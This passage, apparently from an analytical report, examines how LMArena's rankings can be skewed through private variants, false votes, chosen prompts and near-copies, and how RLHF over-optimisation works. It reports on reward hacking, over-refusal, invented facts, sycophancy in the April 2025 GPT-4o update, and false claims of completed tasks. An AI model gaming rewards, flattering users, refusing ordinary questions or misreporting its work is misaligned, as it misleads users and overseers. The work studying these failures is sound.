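Some models also appeared in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the battles that Singh and colleagues collected. The figure was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka. Luck partly explains these maximums too. If the 5,800 battles were spread evenly over three months, there were only about 65 a day, and a model with a true share of 20% would probably have exceeded 30% on its busiest day. But luck doesn't explain a tenfold gap between companies. LMArena openly said that it showed new models and the best models more often because visitors wanted to use them.

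Arena weights votes to correct the ratings for uneven pairing, which works at least if the Bradley-Terry model holds. A company whose models appear in more battles still gets narrower margins of error and more data. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt visitors send to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model runs on someone else's service could request only 20% of the data on its model. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%.

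Arena called the last figure wrong and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, separately from fully open-source ones, and put their share at 29.7%. Together the two groups have 38.6%, close to Arena's number. The measures may also differ, since Arena described its figure as the share of battles "involving an open model". That would count a battle between an open and a closed model in full, although the open model writes only one of the two answers.

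Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to measure how much Arena data improves performance. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers described the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%.

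Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cited earlier work in which ArenaHard and Arena ranked existing models very similarly, but a model trained on Arena data could still gain more on one than on the other.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that the gains were specific to Arena. However, a model that had improved at conversation in general might also score no higher on a multiple-choice test. Human conversations from outside Arena would have been a better check.

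### Models that stop competing

Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by the spring of 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues call this silent deprecation, because Arena did not tell the developers. It affected 80% of closed models, 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models. Part of the gap between closed models and the rest may come from Arena's retirement policy, which lets Arena drop a model when several companies offer better ones at the same price or less.

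Retirement can weaken the chain of comparisons that links old models to new ones if a whole group of models retires before newer ones have been compared with any of them. A retired model keeps its existing links because its old votes stay in the record. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues generated 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. When any two models could be paired, the Bradley-Terry fit ranked all seven correctly. When each could be paired with only a few others, it misplaced four. The simulation shows that a sparse record can distort a ranking, but not that Arena's record had become that sparse.

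An unbroken chain can also mislead if visitors start asking for different things. In a second simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% on another. If the two kinds are equally common and there are no ties, B should win 55% of the time and lead by 35 points. If D retires while visitors are asking only for the first kind, the battles between B and D alone put B 382 points ahead, and D has no later battles in which to narrow that lead.

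Singh and colleagues found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and that Russian alone rose from 1% to almost 16% by December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would therefore have a lower rating than it would have earned on the later mix of prompts. Arena could measure the size of such errors by bringing old models back for new battles, as it once did with GPT-4.

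### Arena's reply on fairness and its new rules

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the system could handle. It said large companies submitted more models because they built more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

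Arena's documents partly support each side's account. The May 2024 policy openly describes anonymous testing but does not mention testing several variants at once. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as updated in mid-2025, adds that all companies may do so. Singh and colleagues counted four private Cohere variants on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their study, and said that Cohere had tested none before. Arena counted nine, including models for interpreting images. It remains disputed whether smaller developers knew what they were allowed to do. Cohere's researchers say they learned this only by asking Arena in November 2024.

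The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena policy in force in October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the rating of every variant tested | Companies receive results privately and can withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed number, only the system's capacity |
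| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for accuracy and visitors' experience |
| List all retired models | A public list, which Arena began in June 2025 |

The policy also reserves only 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so unreleased models can take part in up to 80%. A company can therefore still test ten variants and release the best. Arena labels the rating "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in, which limits how long a rating inflated by luck can go unnoticed.

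Arena changed its rules more in response to the Llama 4 case. A company that wants a model rated on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model public within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has been retested. In April 2026, Arena still let a company choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. The October version of the rules no longer includes that permission.

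Outsiders may find it harder to check the results than LMArena promised in its 2025 policy. LMArena said it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Both 2026 versions of the policy mention only "a fraction" of the data. Researchers can test the method with a sample and Arena's published code, but they can't recalculate the whole leaderboard.

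### What new prompts protect against

Arena's main argument for live voting is that a fixed test's questions and answers may end up in a model's training data. LMSYS pointed out in 2024 that developers train models on most of the text on the internet, which may include them. Visitors to Arena keep writing new prompts, so a company can't train a model on next month's questions.

Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. About 7% of the prompts from December reappeared word for word in January, and about 9% reappeared in the same or nearly the same form. The researchers emphasised this repetition, but at these rates memorised answers would help with only a small share of battles.

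New prompts protect much less against a company that studies the voters. Visitors' taste for long, friendly or well-formatted answers may carry over from one prompt to the next. Meta said it had optimised the experimental Maverick for chat, which doesn't require knowing what visitors will ask. A pleasant style would gain nothing on a fixed test with one correct answer per question. Live votes and fixed tests therefore have different weaknesses, and good results on both are harder to explain by gaming alone.

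### Arena's customers and its newer measures

In 2024 the project's only funding was gifts of money and computing credits, which LMSYS said came with "no strings attached". Arena became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month, according to Sacra. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $100 million.

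Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Felicis, one of its main investors, says that the world's leading model developers use the paid service. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the income is not recurring. A large customer could therefore quickly cut its spending if it disliked Arena's decisions on sampling, retirement or private tests. But the service is worth buying only if people trust the ratings, so Arena would also lose by favouring a customer too openly. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Constantin describes a case of a payment changing a rating.

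Investors value that trust highly. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In its announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect in real use.

Arena is also moving beyond votes on which answer is better. In Agent Arena, models carry out longer tasks for visitors. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos describes measures of how often the models finish the task and how often they make things up. Sacra lists signs of success and failure that Arena collects from these sessions, such as a user confirming the result or correcting the agent.

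An alignment ranking followed with the October funding round. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, lists three kinds of behaviour that it covers:

- taking actions that the user did not ask for
- attributing statements or facts to the wrong source
- claiming to have finished a task when it is not finished, which Arena calls deceptive completion

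Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

These measures should depend less on taste than votes do, because the friendliness of the accompanying message doesn't affect whether a program runs. But someone still has to establish what happened. If a visitor believes and confirms a false claim that the work is finished, their feedback counts as a success. Arena can detect such cases only by checking the work.

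## Simulated manipulation and proposed defences

Researchers use a stored copy of Arena's votes to test how far false votes can move a model in the ranking, because testing on Arena itself would corrupt a ranking that other people use. They add or change some votes, refit the ratings, and count how many places a chosen model gains. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They tried changing the votes, the prompts and the list of models.

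### Why the ratings respond

All three approaches work because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models roughly by Borda count, which is each model's average share of wins against all the others.

A false vote for a model raises its rating directly. A vote on a battle between two other models can also help the model, because all the ratings are calculated together. If a rival loses a battle it should have won, the rival's rating falls, and models just below may overtake it.

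Models have different strengths, so the mix of prompts can change a model's overall rating even if everyone votes honestly. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) therefore fits a separate set of Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt, while an overall rating averages over whatever visitors ask. Suppose a model wins 80% of its battles in one language and 50% in all others. If that language's share of the prompts rises from 1% to 10%, the model's overall win rate rises from 50.3% to 53%. This raises its rating by about 19 points, nearly the gap between first and fifth place on Arena in November 2026.

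Adding models changes which opponents the fit averages over. As in the earlier voting examples, if A beats a third model more often than B does, adding copies of that model can lift A above B, even if most voters prefer B to A.

### How far the models moved

| What the researchers added | Limit | Largest gain | How widespread the gains were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, chosen by recalculating the ratings | 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models gained more than ten places |
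| Votes, chosen by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | 21 models gained more than ten places |
| Battles on favourable prompts | 10,000 battles | 15 places | Several models entered the top five |
| Copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places | Most gains were between one and seven places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | Both limits | 45 places | 9 models gained more than ten places |

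The gain of 45 places is the most striking result but not typical, since votes alone moved more than twice as many models by over ten places. Changes in rank also exaggerate changes in rating. Fleisig and colleagues found that votes helped a model most when many others were rated less than 50 points above it, because a small rise in rating then moves it past all of them.

Some of the gains from prompts may be luck that the simulation amplified. The researchers added prompts in a language by copying existing battles, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. Copying a few dozen results into thousands of votes also copies their random errors, whereas new visitors writing in Hungarian would not all repeat the same verdicts. Choosing each model's best language out of about 40 makes a lucky result more likely. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found that models tended to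 gain more when their best language had fewer battles. But luck probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because the largest was still 14 places when the researchers grouped prompts by broad traits, such as whether they involved mathematics or creativity.

Rankings also depend on which models are listed, even without manipulation. Adding or removing one family of models, such as all versions of Claude, moved some of the others by up to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced only part of this movement.

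A leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can find similar texts, has a related weakness. It also ranks by Borda count, and it lets developers choose the instructions their model receives. In *One prompt is not enough* (2026), every model tested could reach first place if it had its best instructions and the others had their worst. In the more realistic case where the others kept their default instructions, one model rose from fifth to third.

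### How many votes a live leaderboard would take

Fleisig and colleagues did not test any of the three approaches on the live site. They also assumed that a manipulator casting false votes could tell which anonymous models were answering, which may be difficult in practice. The other two approaches don't require this.

Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes for a dataset of 100,000, or less than 2%. When the researchers varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the test data.

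A large total of votes protects some models less than this suggests. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), a group that included Arena's developers, simulated false votes on a record of 1.7 million. It took 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed one there. The lowest-ranked model tested needed only 381 to climb four places. A model's protection depends mostly on how many votes it and its nearest rivals already have. In Fleisig and colleagues' scaling test, every model's votes grew along with the total, but on Arena much of the total belongs to older models. The leader in one of Arena's autumn 2026 tables had only 4,273 votes.

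The manipulator also has to wait for battles that include the target model. With about 130 models, each nearly equally likely to be selected, any one model appears in about one battle in 65, so those 696 votes required about 45,000 battles. The extra activity gives Arena more chances to notice something unusual.

Far fewer votes can change the leader when researchers search the record for the most damaging change. In an earlier re-analysis, removing two votes was enough. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared removing votes, reversing them and adding new ones. An outsider can only add votes. Adding nine well-chosen votes to a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the leader. But on three of the seven datasets, including Arena's leaderboards for images and websites, even adding 5% more votes did not.

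### Near-copies of one's own model

A company can also rise in the rankings when every vote is honest and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that submit several copies of the same model, or versions so similar that voters can't tell them apart. Each copy collects its own votes, so its rating has its own random error, and the company has several chances to get a high rating by luck. Every copy appears on the leaderboard, whereas companies on Arena have tested variants privately and published the best.

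Suppose ten companies each submit one model and all ten are equally good. Each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies of its model instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

Hays and colleagues assume that a company wants first place on at least one leaderboard, such as the one for open models or for cheap ones. They prove that entering another copy of a model benefits the company if the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning, provided there are enough models and enough votes per pair. The copy also gives the other models a new opponent, which changes their ratings and can hurt the company. This effect becomes small under the same conditions.

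To estimate the gains, they treated Arena's published ratings from January 1, 2026 as the true ones and simulated new votes. One extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were largest on leaderboards such as coding, where pairs of models averaged fewer than 30 votes, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models at the very top gained little because they had few places left to climb.

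More votes would reduce this kind of luck, but even unlimited votes would not remove the advantage that Fleisig and colleagues describe, which comes from averaging over a chosen set of opponents.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models in advance, and no model may then score higher than any model its company placed above it. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1410 and the second 1425, both receive 1410, but if the scores are the other way round, they stand. Either way, the company's best score is that of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy gives it no extra chance at a high score.

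In the simulations, this removed nearly all the gains from copying, although a few models still rose by up to two places. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when companies made moderate mistakes in ranking their own models. However, the method has three weaknesses:

- **Companies may misreport.** A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one may rank the open one first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't drag it down on the open-model leaderboard. Applying the rule separately to each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards.
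- **Companies may not know which model is better.** With enough votes, a wrong ranking from the company would override good evidence. A variant of the method ignores the company's ranking when the models' margins of error no longer overlap.
- **Models arrive one at a time.** A company could submit a copy, see its score, and place the next copy above it, continuing until one was lucky. The proofs assume that all models arrive together, which isn't how Arena works.

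### Training for the benchmark

A company can use near-copies to exploit random error, but it can also train a model specifically for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analysed this second tactic as a game played on fixed benchmarks, which have set questions and no voters. The organiser first announces how the test will work. Developers then decide simultaneously how much extra training to do for it, weighing the cost against the reward for a higher place.

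An outcome is stable if no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. The researchers found that the only possible stable outcome is for nobody to do extra training, which leaves the ranking correct. The weakest developer has no reason to pay for training that leaves it last. Once it stops, the next weakest can stop too and still stay ahead of it, and so on up to the top. But if any developer can overtake the one above it for less than the higher place is worth, it will do so, and no stable outcome exists.

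Their remedy, called tune-before-test, is for the organiser to give every model the same small amount of training on the task before testing it. Extra training helps less and less, so a developer who wants to overtake a rival afterwards has to train much more. The researchers tested this with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of understanding pronouns. Without the common training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 common steps it would take at least 384,668 extra steps.

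The second number is an extrapolation, since the researchers trained the models for only 3,000 steps and extended the fitted curves more than a hundred times further. A large effect is plausible, but the exact figure is unreliable. A much smaller amount of common training might be enough. If a higher place were worth as much as 1,000 training steps, the same curves imply that about four common steps would remove the incentive for the most closely matched pair.

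The theory also assumes that developers know each other's strength and that scores contain no random error. The organiser needs computing power and must be able to train every model, which owners of closed models might not allow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may blur the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts. The method would suit Arena poorly, because training every model to please Arena's voters would rank models that nobody else can use.

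### Changing the calculation

Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence against added models, which counts wins by highly ranked models more heavily. They first rank the models by how many others each beats head to head. Each win then receives the weight

w = (1 − β) + β/r

where r is the winner's place in that first ranking and β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0, all wins count equally. The table shows how much copies of other models could still help.

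| β | Largest gain in places | Average of each model's best gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average. They chose this value using the same data they tested it on, so it may work less well on other data. An agreement of 0.946 means that about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models change order.

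The weighting also changes what a rating means. If votes fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, multiplying a model's wins by w adds 174 × ln w points to its rating. At β = 0.75, first place has a weight of 1 and second place has a weight of 0.625, so two equally good models ranked first and second would be 82 points apart. The ratings would predict that voters prefer the first model 62% of the time, when they have no preference. Arena could therefore use such ratings to order models but not to predict votes.

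Elections offer some support for the idea. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and Nauru has used a version that gives 1/r points for place r. Political scientists cited by Fleisig and colleagues found tactical voting and nomination in both countries, but these tactics seemed much less effective in Nauru. The comparison is loose because voters in Nauru rank all the candidates, while most Arena visitors judge only a few pairs. When Fleisig and colleagues combined visitors into groups large enough to rank every model, using more groups tended to make the rankings less stable.

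Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering lopsided prompts by sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. A large number of prompts in one language could then affect only that language's share of the result. But equal weights make each vote in a small group more powerful. A language with 50 of 100,000 votes now counts for 0.05% of the total. As one of 40 equal groups, it would count for 2.5%, so each of its votes would weigh 50 times as much. Someone also has to choose the groups, and grouping by language would not stop a manipulator who submits mostly mathematics prompts. Fleisig and colleagues also describe a formula that gives each additional similar battle less weight, but they have not tested it.

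Publishing less precise rankings would reduce the reward for small gains. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting scores for the luck that helps models rank highly, showing each model's range of plausible ranks, and grouping similar models into tiers. The method is designed for benchmarks with independent tasks and a fixed list of models, so it would need adapting for Arena. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that making one model overtake another by more than both margins of error took, on average, about 13 times as many changed votes as reversing their order, which is evidence that this approach would help. A company whose model was just below a tier boundary would still have a reason to push it into the higher tier.

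### Checking voters and limiting entries

Arena already had bot protection, activity limits and checks for suspicious users before its work with Huang, Nasr and colleagues. It was then adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Such measures raise the cost of manipulation, which the researchers estimated at only about $440 without any defences. If every battle required a new prompt, each battle would cost about $2.20, and the 45,000 battles in the earlier example would cost about $99,000. That might deter an individual, but it is little to a company that sells AI models. The estimate also assumes that the attacker is an outsider, and a company can recognise its own model more easily than an outsider can.

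These measures also affect honest visitors. Some may behave differently or leave if they have to log in, which would change whose preferences Arena measures. Rejecting repeated prompts would discard ordinary questions that many people ask. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest stopping users from viewing many battles without voting, but this could push people with no opinion to vote at random.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested a check that compares each user's votes with the usual pattern. It caught simulated manipulators who voted at random on other models, but not those who imitated ordinary voters. Publishing slightly altered ratings made the imitators easier to catch, but it also made the public ranking less accurate. The researchers conceded that they could not stop someone with enough money to hire many real people.

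The simplest defence against copies is to limit how many similar models a company may submit. But Arena would have to decide which models are too similar, and Hays and colleagues point out that companies could make small changes to avoid detection. A fixed limit would also penalise a company with many different models.

Arena already restricts entries in other ways. Its October 2026 policy accepts only "first-party" models that are available worldwide, two conditions that weren't in the April version. The first-party condition should make it harder to enter copies of someone else's model. Arena also requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and a company can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, even if its model happens to be ahead. The policy still allows several variants of one company's model.

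### Compared with chess

Chess has no direct equivalent of near-copies, because a person can't enter a tournament as five players, but other chess rules are closer to the proposed defences. The US federation limits how many points a player can gain from one opponent, and Arena could similarly limit the influence of one account or one group of similar prompts, though both limits only slow a manipulator down. Arena could also check its ratings using battles judged by a separate group of known voters, as chess does with games against outsiders, but this group would be less like the public whose preferences Arena wants to measure.

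FIDE discourages last-minute attempts to raise a rating by averaging six monthly lists and requiring at least 40 games. Arena's minimum number of votes and its "preliminary" label serve a similar purpose, but the rating is public from the first day, when a company has most to gain from it. Averaging over six months would make a lucky high rating at launch less valuable, but it would also delay recognition of a model that really is better, perhaps until its developer has replaced it.

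## Training experiments with rating-style rewards

A company that wants to climb a leaderboard has to look for votes, prompts or near-copies that raise its ranking, while RLHF searches for high scores automatically. An answer may score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. The language model therefore behaves like a strategic player, whether or not it has anything like an intention to cheat.

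If the reward model's errors were only random noise, they would do limited damage. If true quality and the error in the score are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across answers, half of any lead in score is real, as in the earlier example of a company that tests ten variants. Training would then improve quality by half as much as the score, but more training would not make the answers worse. Researchers call the growing gap between score and quality over-optimisation, and their experiments test whether quality only rises more slowly than the score or eventually falls.

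### One reward model checks another

In 2022 Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation without collecting new human choices. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to score well with the first reward model, and used the second to score the same answers. The two sets of scores were close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model's scores were higher, and the gap grew. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

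This test finds only errors that the two halves don't share. For example, both halves presumably contained crowdworkers' votes for answers with broken web links, so both reward models would overrate such answers and give them similar scores. The real over-optimisation was probably larger than the gap between the two models' scores.

The researchers also saw over-optimisation in the models' behaviour. Early in the project, many models answered every slightly sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Refusing to answer is easy to learn and earns a very high score for harmlessness, while being helpful is much harder. Training had pushed harmlessness too far without making the models helpful enough. The researchers partly solved this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

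Bai and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each answer's probability, averaged over the trained model's answers. During much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They suggest this happens because a small change to the model raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

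### A large model in place of people

Measuring true quality throughout training, so as to see when it falls, would take a great many human votes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, this model labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against them.

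They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula

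R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast over-optimisation sets in. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25 and fall back to its starting level at 25. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d.

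Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the smaller model, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In this experiment, the gold model gave every answer one score and applied a fixed standard without error. There were no cycles in the preferences and no disagreements between judges. Over-optimisation still appeared, because the experiment violated the assumption that nobody acts on the score. A more flexible model of preferences could not have prevented this, since a single scale was enough to order all the answers.

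### Newer measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true quality of possible answers follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The average improvement can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The formula resembles the earlier calculation of the best of ten variants, because the best of N random draws from a normal curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A model can choose only among answers about which the comparisons say something, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers.

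If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises this limit by only 38%. Developers should therefore let the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts from Arena and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, but here too a reward model made the judgments instead of people.

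In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, against reward models built on the same two base models. They defined true quality as the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models, and checked this measure against LLM judges from another family. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward did not correspond to any gain in true quality. Quality levelled off instead of falling. They attribute this to the penalty that developers usually subtract from the reward as a model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues had switched this penalty off in most of their experiments.

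Both reward models picked the better answer in 79.8% of pairs that they had not seen in training, yet they produced opposite habits. After training against the Qwen reward model, the language models invented details about nonexistent laws, novels or towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. After training against the Llama reward model, they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore doesn't show what a language model will learn from it.

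Wang and colleagues also tested random checks, in which the gold score replaced the reward and the model was penalized if the reward had been much too high. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones with the same average penalty. When they instead checked only answers with suspicious scores, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check. The evidence is weak, but the pattern resembles chess players keeping their ratings just low enough to enter a restricted section.

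Developers often try to fix a reward model, for example by lowering the scores it gives to lists and headings, but learn whether the fix worked only after training. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to predict part of the effect. They score a sample of the current model's answers with both the old and the new reward model. If the change in score is more favorable for answers with more headings than for other answers to the same prompt, training should produce more headings.

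The researchers fixed their predictions before 54 training runs, which combined six starting models with eight altered reward models and one control. They excluded two of the eight altered reward models because many answers grew until they reached the length limit. For the other six, the predictions gave the correct direction for all 20 changes where the forecast agreed across starting models, and explained 82% of the variation in the size of the changes. The researchers were less successful at predicting whether the answers would get better. Their ranking of the repairs by unearned reward was nearly right for the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the true order had reversed.

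### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week. To test whether it helped, they trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One model's comparisons all involved answers from an early language model, while the other's also included answers from later, better ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tracked this process over several rounds using a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

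Retraining the reward model creates a new problem, because it learns from answers the language model wrote. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that standard training ignores the language model's influence on the next reward model. In their analysis, the language model exploits an error in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce the error. They call this "alignment collapse" and find it most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

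Their remedy adds a correction to the reward that lowers the score of an answer the reward model overrates, especially if training on that answer would change the reward model a lot. The exact correction would take too much computation for a language model, so they use two approximations. One requires knowing people's true preferences. The other estimates the reward model's error from how its scores changed at the last retraining.

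The experiments tested both approximations on Llama-3.2-1B, with an unchanged copy of the model standing in for human annotators. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared each version's answers to 817 questions with those of a model trained in the standard way. Excluding ties, the version that used the annotators' preferences won 63.2% of comparisons, and the version that estimated the error won 54.6%. The second comparison had 374 ties, and if each counts as half a win, the rate falls to 52.5%. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs, so checking the answers for truth would have been a more direct test.

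### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known public case of over-optimisation is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

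The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, called this signal "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it said the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The company had earlier said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

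User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. The company had told its testers to look at tone and style, but not explicitly at sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in A/B tests, which compare reactions to two versions of a product, had responded well.

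User ratings were an important cause of the flattery, but not the only one. OpenAI also chose how much weight to give them and trusted favourable user tests over its own testers' doubts. Only an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal could show how much of the flattery came from it. The episode isn't evidence against the Bradley-Terry model in particular, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses comparisons between two. It shows what can happen when a company trains a model to win people's immediate approval, however it collects that approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* also acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

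### Preference training without a reward model

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It trains the language model directly on people's choices, and its formula can be derived from the ordinary method in five steps.

1. Ordinary training looks for the model π that maximises the average reward r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.
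2. For any fixed reward, mathematicians know the exact solution, π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The number Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1.
3. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z(x).
4. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The chance that y beats y′ is then 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)).
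5. Training changes π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, using the same loss as a reward model.

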